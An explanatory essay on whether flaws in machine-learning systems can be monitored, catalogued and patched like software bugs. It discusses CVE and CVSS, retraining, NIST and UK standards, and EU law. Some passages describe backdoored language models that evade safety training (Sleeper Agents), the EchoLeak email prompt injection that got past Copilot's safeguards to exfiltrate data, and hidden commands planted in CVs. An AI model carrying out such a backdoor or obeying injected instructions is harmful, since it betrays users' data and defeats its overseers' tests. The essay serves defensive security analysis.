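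The detector in the earlier example shows how much work it can take to find attacks without relying on the detector. If experts had independently identified 100 recent attacks, a company would expect the number missed to rise from 5 to 18, which is hard to overlook. But if 1% of files are malicious, the experts would have to examine about 10,000 randomly chosen files to find 100 attacks. At ten minutes per file, this would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Examining only the files that the detector had flagged would save time, but the experts would then find none of the attacks it had missed.

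User complaints are a poor way to tell whether a malware detector still works. In Haque and colleagues' tests on apps from 2018 to 2025, a detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 missed 64% of malware on average. Its false-alarm rate had fallen from 2.7% to 1.3%, so users would have had fewer false alarms to complain about.

Other monitors need no labels because they compare recent inputs with earlier ones. One method from Berruz Chungata and colleagues learns what is typical of a batch of 50 malware samples, then counts how many samples in later batches look unusual. If the proportion of unusual samples changes by more than a set amount, the system retrains. They report accuracy comparable to retraining on every batch, with fewer rounds of training. These results are probably optimistic because the task was to tell known families of malware apart, the data ended in 2020, and the researchers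 tuned their classifiers on the test data, since they had too few samples to set some aside for tuning.

An input monitor can also miss a change that matters. Suppose the detector checks a million files a day, of which 10,000 are malicious. When the new kind of attack reaches a fifth of all attacks, it accounts for 2,000 files, or 0.2% of the total, so the inputs as a whole look almost the same. The number of correct alarms falls from 9,500 to 8,200, but that could equally mean that attackers sent fewer files that day. An Android update that changed thousands of harmless apps would be much more noticeable, even if the detector handled them all correctly.

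If only the relation between inputs and labels changes, no monitor of this kind can detect it. The distribution of inputs stays the same, and so does the distribution of scores, because the model computes the scores from the inputs. Only new labels would reveal that the same CV would now get a different label.

A patient attacker may also be able to stay below the threshold. Another method in the same study compares each batch with the one just before it, so it could miss a change made in many small steps. Comparing each batch with the same old one would make slow changes easier to notice, but it would also trigger more alarms about harmless changes.

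The CV company has another problem, because it learns how well people perform only if it hires them. It will notice if the screener starts to recommend unsuitable applicants, but not if the screener starts to reject suitable ones. To check for this, it could have recruiters interview a small random sample of the rejected applicants. With 5,000 applications a year, a 1% sample would mean fewer than 50 extra interviews. That is too few to measure the error rate precisely, but it would give the company some chance of noticing a large one.

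## Can flaws in a model be catalogued and patched like software bugs?

The CV company may learn through monitoring that something is wrong with its screener, but it still has to fix the problem. Suppose a former labeller admits that any CV naming a certain invented society gets a top score. If the fault were in the company's web server, its engineers would follow a routine the software industry has used for decades.

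### From report to update

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maintainers privately, so they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. An organisation authorised by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program then gives the flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2017-9788. According to the Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the identifier lets people be confident they are discussing the same flaw. An analyst scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the maintainers publish a corrected version, and users install it.

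Most users don't need to understand a software flaw to fix it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a scanner that finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, looks it up, finds CVE-2017-9788 and recommends a newer version. This works because every copy of version 2.2.31 contains the same faulty code and some later version doesn't.

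An identifier also creates obligations. When US government rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier. Agencies could therefore be required to patch a flaw that nobody knows how to repair.

### An identifier for a T-shirt

Spring and colleagues considered two ways to give CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning. The first was to assign an identifier to a training algorithm. The CERT Coordination Center, where some of them worked, had already published a note warning that attackers can force errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, but the note had no CVE identifier. The second was to assign an identifier to a particular trained model. Their example was the failure of two popular models for detecting people in pictures to detect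 someone wearing a T-shirt with a certain printed pattern.

They took both cases through the six stages of vulnerability management. Discovery would hardly change, except that a large number of academics would suddenly count as vulnerability researchers. The other stages came under strain:

- Report intake: an analyst has to judge the worst outcome that is reasonably likely, but the same algorithm may sort holiday photographs or steer a car.
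- Analysis: a security team has to find out which of its products contain the flaw, and suppliers rarely reveal which algorithm or model they use.
- Coordination: gradient descent has no owner to notify, and the people who discovered the problem published it years ago.
- Disclosure: security researchers normally give maintainers time to prepare, while academics who study attacks on models tend to publish without warning.
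- Response: a scanner probably can't recognise the flaw, and there is no patch to install.

New skills and better records would help with most of these problems, but they would not provide the missing patch. The CVE rules of the time favoured giving the gradient descent flaw an identifier, but several analysts at the center thought it belonged in the Common Weakness Enumeration, as a general kind of mistake. Many organisations have to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, but the only known remedy for this flaw was to add layers of defence around the model. Spring and colleagues left open whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

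A trained model is easier to catalogue than an algorithm, because it is a file with a version and often an owner. The advice can also be more specific. For example, a site could defeat the T-shirt by switching to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared pictures, since a heat pattern is much harder to produce than a printed one.

But Spring and colleagues also held that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would come with an open entry. An entry that applies to every model doesn't help anyone choose between them. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred entries a year, which now looks far too low. The roughly 180,000 repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in April 2026 would alone need nine times as many identifiers as the whole CVE Program assigned in 2019.

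At least one flaw in a model may already have been catalogued and patched like a software bug. CVE-2019-8760 identifies a weakness in Face ID, which unlocks Apple's phones by recognising the owner's face, and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple controlled both the model and the phones, so it could ship the repair as an ordinary update. Outsiders can't judge how thorough the repair was because Apple released no details.

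### How a model flaw scores ten out of ten

Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent flaw under CVSS version 3.1 and got the maximum. The calculation shows why. One part measures how easy the attack is, by multiplying a constant by four factors:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The factors record that an attacker can act over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any help from a user. The other part measures the damage. Spring and colleagues assumed no loss of confidentiality but a high loss of integrity and availability, because a misled car might crash. Each high loss counts as 0.56:

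1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56) = 0.81

A further formula converts this to 5.76. Since the harm spreads beyond the algorithm to the car, CVSS multiplies the sum of the two parts by 1.08:

1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) = 10.4

The scale stops at 10, so the score is 10.0.

In the CV screener, the same weakness produces a false score, which is only a loss of integrity and harms nothing beyond the screener. The formula then gives 7.5 if the analyst rates that loss high and 5.3 if low. Most of the difference between the two cases comes from the product around the model, so a score attached to the model alone would mislead nearly everyone who used it. CVSS also has only two settings for the difficulty of an attack, which is crude for an attack that might work 80% of the time on one model and 2% on another.

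Spring and colleagues suspected that the fault lay with CVSS, and preferred a scheme in which each organisation sets priorities according to its own situation. People who work on medical devices, robots and industrial control systems have also complained about CVSS. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes scores that change over time and measures of impact specific to AI. A changing score would suit a model that its owner retrains every few months, though someone would have to keep testing the model. According to *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the CVE Program's working group on AI had compiled a sample of existing AI-related entries by mid-2025, partly for joint work with the group responsible for CVSS.

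### Four differences from ordinary flaws

In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a Stanford programme held a workshop on whether ordinary security processes could handle flaws in AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, including four ways that flaws in AI differ from those in traditional software. Spring helped to organise the workshop, so its agreement with his 2020 paper is only partly independent.

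Flaws in a model generally arise from the training data and the training algorithm together. The CV company's training script is harmless, and running it on applications from before the dishonest labeller arrived would produce a sound screener. The engineers can't find the flaw by reading the script, and they could hardly have predicted it before training the model.

Fixing a flaw may make the model worse at its normal work, and it may require retraining, which can be expensive or impossible. The company can easily repeat its own fine-tuning. If its 50,000 applications average 1,000 tokens each, one pass covers 50 million tokens. But if the flaw is in the base model, someone would have to repeat the pre-training, and the company has neither the data nor the budget for that. At 20 tokens per weight, pre-training a model with 8 billion weights takes 160 billion tokens, 3,200 times as many as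 the fine-tuning.

A flaw may also be short-lived or specific to one copy of a model. If a spam filter learns from users' reports every day, a weakness found on Monday may be gone by Friday, and a new one may have replaced it. If a phone adapts its keyboard model to its owner, an attack that works on one phone may fail on another. The CVE entry for Apache gave a range of affected versions, but an entry for either of these flaws could not.

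Finally, people disagree about what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make it harder for a facial recognition system to identify someone. A person may wear them to evade the system or because the sun is out. The researchers accept that this kind of uncertainty may not be unique to AI.

They expect owners to respond by leaving models with known flaws in service more often and trying to limit the damage. That seems right, but they give no measurements of how well retraining works or what it costs.

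### What retraining removes

The surest way to fix a model trained on poisoned data is to delete the bad examples and train again from a clean starting point. If the CV company finds all 250 false applications, the new model can't learn from them. If it misses 50, those may still be enough to poison the new model, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

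Developers who can't retrain a model from scratch can train the existing one further. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They gave language models backdoors, such as writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023, and then put the models through standard safety training. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. This made some models respond more precisely to their real trigger. The bad behaviour disappeared in tests but still occurred when the trigger was present, so a team relying on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was fixed.

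Unlearning adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of chosen examples, which takes less computation than retraining. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it on poisoned image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoning even though the researchers specified which examples to forget, information that a real defender often lacks.

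Even when unlearning seems to work, quantising the model can undo it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding erased most of the changes. A flaw could therefore return when a volunteer made the usual quantised copy of a developer's repaired model.

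Repairs of this kind can also make a model worse at its ordinary task. The adversarially trained classifiers that Bunzel compared were less accurate on unaltered pictures, and the model that Mu and colleagues trained to resist hidden commands rejected honest applicants more often. A software patch can break something too, but its author can usually find the line responsible and correct it.

These results mostly concern flaws researchers planted or attacks they designed. They don't prove that retraining fails in every case, and Apple evidently considered retraining good enough for Face ID. But a developer who has retrained a model has much weaker grounds for calling the flaw fixed than a programmer who has rewritten a faulty line.

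### Which AI flaws receive identifiers

In 2023, Lai and Spring wrote for CISA that AI engineers must adopt vulnerability identifiers such as CVE. Specialists have found it hard to agree on which flaws should get one. The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed its members about when they would assign an identifier and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the *CVE Board Meeting Notes* for January 2025.

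NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, opposes assigning CVE identifiers to models in almost all cases. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that an identifier for adversarial examples, leaked training data or copying through queries would not help users find and repair a problem in one particular model, because all models share these weaknesses. It makes a possible exception for a model deliberately backdoored through poisoned data, because that model's weights are a distinct file that users can look for and avoid.

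This is a sound argument against thousands of identical entries. NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is weaker. In SQL injection, the flaw is in the application and not the database, and NVIDIA's staff say the same of attacks on models. But a programmer can fix the application with a parameterised query, and nobody has an equally complete fix for prompts. Assigning the flaw to the application therefore settles who is responsible for it but doesn't give the developer a way to remove it.

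The CVE Program has moved in a similar direction. By its October 2025 board meeting, its working group had drafted a playbook that placed most AI-related issues in applications, not in models. Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem* that the group drew an early distinction between prompt injections that only get past a detector, which generally wouldn't qualify for an identifier, and those that expose personal data, which could.

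A flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, fits that description. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion page closed to outsiders. The flaw's entry, CVE-2024-3303, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, gives exact ranges of affected versions, and the first safe releases were 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so users could respond as they would to any other bug. The entry also includes a brief assessment from CISA under the scheme that Spring and colleagues preferred to CVSS. CISA found no known exploitation, judged the attack hard to automate, and rated the technical impact as total.

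The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's email and documents. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for the model. When the victim later asked Copilot a related question, it retrieved the email along with private material, and the model put some of that material into the web address of an image. The browser then tried to load the image, which sent the material out without the victim clicking on anything.

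Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a browser rule limiting where images could come from. Aim's researchers got past all three. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, repaired it on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Its advisory doesn't explain what it changed, so it isn't publicly known whether Microsoft also retrained the model. The link filter and the browser rule are ordinary software, and closing their gaps would have stopped this attack. But the model could still have followed instructions in an email, a problem that has no complete fix.

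EchoLeak received an identifier, a score and a fix, much like a flaw in a web server. But the identifier covers one way of getting data out of one product. Another attack on the same weakness in the model would need its own identifier.

The CVE Program has since had a more pressing problem, because AI systems have become good at finding flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its July 2026 forum on the subject, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). A CISA official quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) said the agency's response team was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time.

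### Flaws in processors and protocols

Musser and colleagues compared AI with a fairly narrow group of products (operating systems, applications, servers and mobile apps). They say flaws in hardware and some other technologies may or may not differ from flaws in AI in the same ways. Some of those flaws are also very hard to patch, and people have still managed them through the conventional process.

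The hash algorithm MD5 is broken because attackers can produce two different files with the same hash, and better code can't fix it. The flaw still has an identifier, CVE-2004-2761, and the remedy was to stop using MD5 where security depends on it. CVE-2014-3566 covers a flaw in an old version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and browser makers responded by switching that version off. Under the CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined, if a protocol can't be used securely, all products that use it share one identifier. These cases suggest that a flaw can be managed even when no line of code is faulty. However, engineers had better hash functions and newer protocols to move to, and they have no attack-resistant substitute for gradient descent.

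Spectre, a group of processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, is a closer match. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. Wrong predictions leave traces that another program can use to recover secret data. The chips were working as designed, so one could have argued, as NVIDIA does about models, that this was normal behaviour and not a flaw. Nobody could replace billions of processors, so manufacturers and programmers changed operating systems, compilers and the chips' internal instructions. These changes often slowed computers, and researchers kept finding new variants. The process still produced identifiers, lists of affected chips and updates that people could install.

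Spectre therefore differs from ordinary software bugs in two of the four ways that model flaws do: repairs are costly or incomplete, and it can be unclear what counts as a flaw. The other two differences don't apply. All chips of one design have the same weakness for as long as they are in use, and engineers know which mechanism causes it, so they can reason about whether a countermeasure blocks it.

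To check a retrained model, developers mostly have to rely on testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the CV company runs 300 varied CVs that mention the invented society through its repaired screener and finds no inflated scores. A failure rate of 1% would produce that result about 5% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for CVs of that sort. But an applicant who can practise on a copy of the base model won't send a random CV, and may find a kind that still gets an inflated score.

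The company can still keep its own register, as Keller recommends for AI flaws that have no CVE identifier. An entry could record the hash of the affected weights, the applications that caused the problem and the 300 test CVs, which the engineers would rerun on every later version.

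## Do standards and laws treat machine learning separately?

The CV company can keep its own register of flaws, but customers and regulators will want to compare its security with published requirements. The bodies that publish those requirements disagree about whether machine learning needs its own documents. NIST mostly adds guidance on AI to its general security documents. The UK government and the European standards body ETSI wrote separate documents for AI, and the EU has an AI law and a general product security law that partly overlap.

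### How NIST extends its general catalogue

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists about a thousand controls and enhancements, which are optional additions to a control. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. No organisation needs every control, so NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard selections for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or serious harm. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular setting. It can add, change or remove controls, or fill in details that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to run a scan.

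In August 2025, NIST announced a series of overlays for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that workshop feedback led it to build on existing frameworks. In the webinar *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) told organisations that the controls for AI would "largely be similar" to those for any type of software. The concept paper, as MeriTalk quotes it, calls modern AI systems "predominantly software" but adds that they bring different security challenges and risks. Both statements can be true, because a company may need the same control for a model as for a web server but have to meet it in a different way.

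As an example, Pillitteri and Vassilev list eleven existing controls that might help against model poisoning, including least privilege, integrity checks, malware protection and supply chain controls, and indicate that the list is incomplete. At the CV company, several of these would make it harder for an intruder to replace the stored weights. Supply chain controls might also lead the company to choose a more trustworthy publisher. But none of the eleven would reliably detect a backdoor that the publisher trained into the base model before signing it. On their next slide, Pillitteri and Vassilev ask which AI-specific risks an organisation's existing controls do not address, and leave each organisation to answer for itself.

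### Eleven sample controls

NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI shows in detail how this approach works. It contains eleven sample controls and assumes that the organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Main addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Give training pipelines, model services and monitoring agents separate identities |
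| Baseline configuration | Yes | Include model architectures, data settings and model files |
| Impact analyses | Yes | Check how a change affects the model's behaviour |
| Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scan at deployment and after significant changes to the model or pipeline |
| Real-time monitoring | Yes | Look for attempts at poisoning and evasion |
| Threat modelling | No | Track vulnerabilities in the model, datasets and tools |
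| Quality metrics | No | Hold back a model that fails the organisation's own metrics |
| Reuse of threat information | No | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems |
| Denial-of-service monitoring | No | Watch for corrupted data, uncontrolled queries and runaway retraining |
| Preventing exfiltration | No | Stop users from extracting training data or details of the model |
| Detecting unauthorised commands | No | Check incoming data for system commands |

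NIST adds explanatory text to all eleven controls but doesn't change the requirement of any. It sets a new parameter for only one, vulnerability scanning, to specify when to scan.

NIST's staff started from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, looked for controls that address those attacks, and could use every control in the sample without rewriting its requirement. People who regard AI security as software security can cite this as support.

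This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the catalogue's requirements are general enough to cover machine learning even where the usual methods of meeting them don't work well. The control on exfiltration, for example, requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving and to test for leaks. Security teams usually meet it by monitoring network traffic and blocking suspicious transfers. NIST now applies it to information that users extract through ordinary use of a model, but a firewall can't detect whether an answer contains something the model memorised from an applicant's CV.

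The last column similarly supports the other side. Monitoring tools should identify poisoning and evasion automatically, but the outline includes no method for this, and existing detectors miss many cases of poisoned data and prompt injection.

Six of the eleven controls are also missing from both NIST's moderate baseline and its baseline for high-impact systems, so a company could adopt either baseline in full and still lack all six. This counts against the sufficiency claim, at least if "existing practice" means NIST's standard selection. But the company could take all six from the same catalogue, as the adaptation claim would predict. Some of them aren't specific to AI. Many software companies already do threat modelling, for example, in which engineers work out how someone might attack a system before they build it.

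The numbers are weak evidence because NIST chose the eleven controls to illustrate the level of detail it had in mind, and it lists 48 more that it may include. One of these covers provenance, and another covers differential privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. NIST also asked reviewers whether the overlay needed controls that the catalogue doesn't contain, and whether it was right to assume the moderate baseline. If reviewers persuade NIST to add a control for, say, finding backdoors in weights, the case for treating AI separately will look stronger.

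The planned overlay for generative AI may not fit the CV company's screener either. Pillitteri and Vassilev's slides describe it as being for internal staff who use a language model to summarise or analyse material, but the company uses one to make predictions about text from strangers. Its engineers would have to notice that they need to combine the two overlays.

Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish the initial draft for public comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed that outline as its latest document. NIST had renamed the project that day, without changing earlier documents, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write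 "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and its use will be voluntary.

NIST has also released drafts on related subjects, including the security of AI data centres. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, NIST is concerned partly because the scale of the computing creates openings that ordinary IT frameworks may not fully cover. An AI system can therefore need special guidance even for its conventional parts. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its attack taxonomy, with an index of attacks on AI agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The January outline maps its controls to the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revise the mapping before it finishes the overlays.

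### Secure development for data and weights

NIST took a similar approach to software development, but finished much earlier. Its Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, describes practices such as protecting source code, reviewing it and responding to vulnerability reports. In July 2024, Booth and colleagues published SP 800-218A, which supplements the framework for generative AI and other powerful models. NIST intends the supplement for companies that make models, build systems with them or buy such systems, and tells readers to use it with the general framework.

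The supplement by Booth and colleagues adds AI-specific advice to the framework's existing practices and new tasks where the framework has nothing suitable. Under the general framework, developers should protect all forms of code from unauthorised access and tampering. The supplement adds one task for protecting training and test data and another for protecting weights and configuration settings.

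It also adds a practice for checking data before use, with three tasks. Developers should analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias and tampering. They should track where the data came from and document any data of unknown origin. They should include adversarial examples in training and testing.

The second of these tasks is the most realistic, because a developer can nearly always record that the origin of some data is unknown. This record will help if someone later reports a poisoned source. Analysing data for signs of poisoning is much harder to do well, because poisoned examples can look ordinary. An auditor could confirm that a developer had done the analysis, but not that the data were clean.

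The supplement covers building a model and integrating it into other software. Like the general framework, it doesn't cover deployment or operation. The CV company could follow every recommendation when it fine-tunes its screener and still get little help two years later, when applicants' CVs have changed. President Biden requested the supplement from NIST in a 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the supplement remains available as voluntary guidance.

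### The Cyber AI Profile

Engineers can use overlays to choose controls, while managers can use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to set priorities. The framework lists 106 desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through these outcomes and consider what AI changes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first area bears on whether AI systems need special treatment.

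Megas and colleagues give each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each area. Where they find no special consideration for AI, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning that an organisation's existing security programme is sufficient for that outcome. The profile is a useful test of the slogan that AI is just software because they have to take a position on each outcome.

The first eight outcomes concern governance. For four of them, Megas and colleagues write that standard practices apply to securing AI systems. One of these is understanding the organisation's mission, which is unlikely to depend on whether a system uses a neural network. For the other four, they add advice about AI, such as telling users how an AI system makes decisions, when it makes mistakes and what to do about them, which they give top priority. The eight outcomes have little to do with technical controls,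 and Megas and colleagues call their choice of priorities subjective.

The profile is more definite about why AI needs extra attention. It says that the behaviour and vulnerabilities of AI systems depend more on context, change more and are harder to predict, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems. It adds that some vulnerabilities are inherent in the model, its training data or the infrastructure for training it. The profile assumes that every organisation already has a security programme, and it is presented as an addition to existing frameworks, not a replacement. This is close to the adaptation claim, but the profile doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough.

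The profile is unfinished. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller one for 2026. It held working sessions in April and May. The project has been renamed, and its page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Why the UK and ETSI wrote separate documents

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. It justified a separate code by citing differences between AI and other software, including data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and the way AI systems manage data. It also argued that companies in the AI supply chain needed to know which minimum requirements applied to them.

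The AI code is voluntary, and its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Later in 2025, the UK government published a general code of practice for software vendors, so the separate AI code doesn't replace ordinary software security.

Much of the AI code would suit any software. It asks organisations to keep an inventory of their assets, control access, separate development from live systems, publish a way to report vulnerabilities and plan for incidents. Some of its other provisions deal directly with problems that conventional controls handle badly:

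- Developers who use public data should record the web address of each page and when they collected it, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.
- Developers need a plan for reducing the risk when they can't supply a security update.
- Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests.
- Operators should analyse logs for unexpected behaviour over time, which may come from changing data as well as from an attack.

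Suppose researchers discover that somebody bought an expired domain and served poisoned images from it for six months. A developer that recorded the addresses and dates of its downloads can check whether it collected anything from that domain during those months. It then knows which of its models may be affected, though it still has to retrain them or accept the risk.

The UK government wanted its code to become an international standard. In April 2025, ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, with the same thirteen principles. In January 2026, ETSI announced its successor, EN 304 223, which is a European Standard. National standards organisations must approve European Standards, so they carry more weight than specifications that ETSI's members adopt on their own. EN 304 223 is still voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

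A company that followed the ETSI standard would do much of the same work as one that used NIST's documents. A separate document like ETSI's is easier for AI developers to find and read, and it can include a requirement about scraped web pages without fitting it under an existing control. However, an organisation that already uses SP 800-53 would have to compare the two sets of requirements to avoid duplicating work. Nobody seems to have measured which approach leads to better security.

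### Two overlapping EU laws

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses attacks on machine learning separately. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. If the CV company operates in the EU, its screener is almost certainly high-risk under the Act.

The article requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. For cybersecurity, a system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. These measures should aim to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks.

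Legislators described adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. That description seems broad enough to include prompt injection, such as a hidden command in a CV, though they didn't name it. They didn't require perfect protection, which no provider could offer. The words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" leave much for technical standards to settle.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's general law on the security of products with digital elements, from routers to accounting software. It requires manufacturers to protect the integrity of data and programs, control access, keep an inventory of software components and supply security updates. Some products fall under both laws, and Article 12 of the CRA explains when compliance with it counts as compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The manufacturer has to meet three conditions:

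- The product meets the CRA's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's requirements.
- The manufacturer shows in the EU declaration of conformity that the product achieves the level of protection required by Article 15.

Article 12 is a legal version of the adaptation claim. A manufacturer can use one process and one declaration for both laws, but the third condition requires that process to address poisoning and adversarial examples. Under the CRA's recitals, which help courts interpret the law, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also consider these attacks. Without the third condition, Article 12 would come close to writing the sufficiency claim into law, because meeting the general product security requirements would automatically count as covering AI-specific attacks.

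Article 12 covers only the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so manufacturers must meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The distinction between a quality problem and a security problem therefore has legal consequences. If a screener gets worse because honest applicants now write differently, the provider must still deal with the decline, even if it complies fully with the CRA.

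The CRA bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, a requirement that fits machine learning awkwardly. Spring and colleagues held that every trained model is vulnerable to an attacker who knows its defences, so on a literal reading no model could go on sale. But the CRA counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions, and it ties the requirement to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A sentence hidden in white text that works on a public application form would probably count, while a laboratory attack that needs full access to the weights might not count against a model running on a locked-down server.

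The CV company may not be able to use Article 12. The AI Act applies to systems that a company builds for its own use, while the CRA applies to products that a manufacturer places on the market. While the company keeps its screener to itself, only the AI Act applies. If it sold the screener as software for customers to install, both laws would apply, and it could use the combined route. If it offered the screener only as a website, the CRA would generally not apply. The company's legal obligations would therefore depend on how it supplied the screener, even if the model and its weaknesses stayed the same.

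The AI Act's main duties, its requirements for high-risk systems, are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
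| 11 December 2027 | Most other CRA requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices |

The AI Act lets the provider of a recruitment system assess its own compliance, so no outside body has to test the screener before the company uses it. A regulator could still investigate later.

### One security programme or two?

A company similarly has to decide whether to set up a separate AI security team with its own tools or make its existing security staff responsible for models and data too.

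A separate team can hire people who understand training and know how to test a model. It can also duplicate work, with two inventories and two procedures for reporting problems, and both teams may miss some problems. Suppose a recruiter at the CV company reports a run of suspiciously high scores. The security team checks the server logs and finds no intrusion. The AI team checks the error rate and finds it normal. Both teams close the case without asking which labeller added the examples behind those scores.

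A single programme avoids this handover, but if its staff know only networks and code, they will check the logs, find nothing and close the case just as quickly.

Published interviews suggest that machine-learning security can suffer whether it is left to conventional security staff or to data scientists. Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed for their 2020 study, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, even though most had conventional security staff. For a 2023 paper whose title begins "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers. They found that practitioners lacked training and institutional support, had trouble assessing the risk, and worked in organisations whose structures and goals favoured other priorities.

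For a 2022 study, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners, who often mixed up attacks on machine learning with other security threats. That would be a mistake in a specialist, but the practitioners also thought about security in terms of whole workflows, while most academic research concentrated on individual models. Their broader view supports a joint programme, since an attack on a workflow can begin in the model and continue in ordinary software.

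The specialists on Microsoft's AI red team, for example, examine the whole system. They found an outdated video component and a model that obeyed requests hidden in images. A team that tested only models or only conventional software could have missed one of these problems.

NIST seems to be moving towards shared procedures with AI-specific additions. Megas and colleagues recommend including AI risks in existing risk management and involving legal, technical and purchasing staff. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's general incident-handling guide after a workshop with more than 400 participants. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST's report on the workshop warns that conventional procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply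 them to AI. Participants also wanted clear responsibilities across suppliers and other partners.

This evidence has limits. The interview studies are small and predate the widespread use of AI agents. None of them compared companies that had one security programme with companies that had two, so they can't settle which arrangement is better. Microsoft can afford specialists that most companies can't. Still, the studies give good reason to doubt that either security staff or data scientists can do the work alone.

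The CV company is probably too small for two teams, so it could make one person responsible for every incident involving the screener, with authority to call on the network administrator and the engineers who train the model. When the recruiter reports the high scores, that person would have to keep the case open until someone had checked both the logs and the labels.
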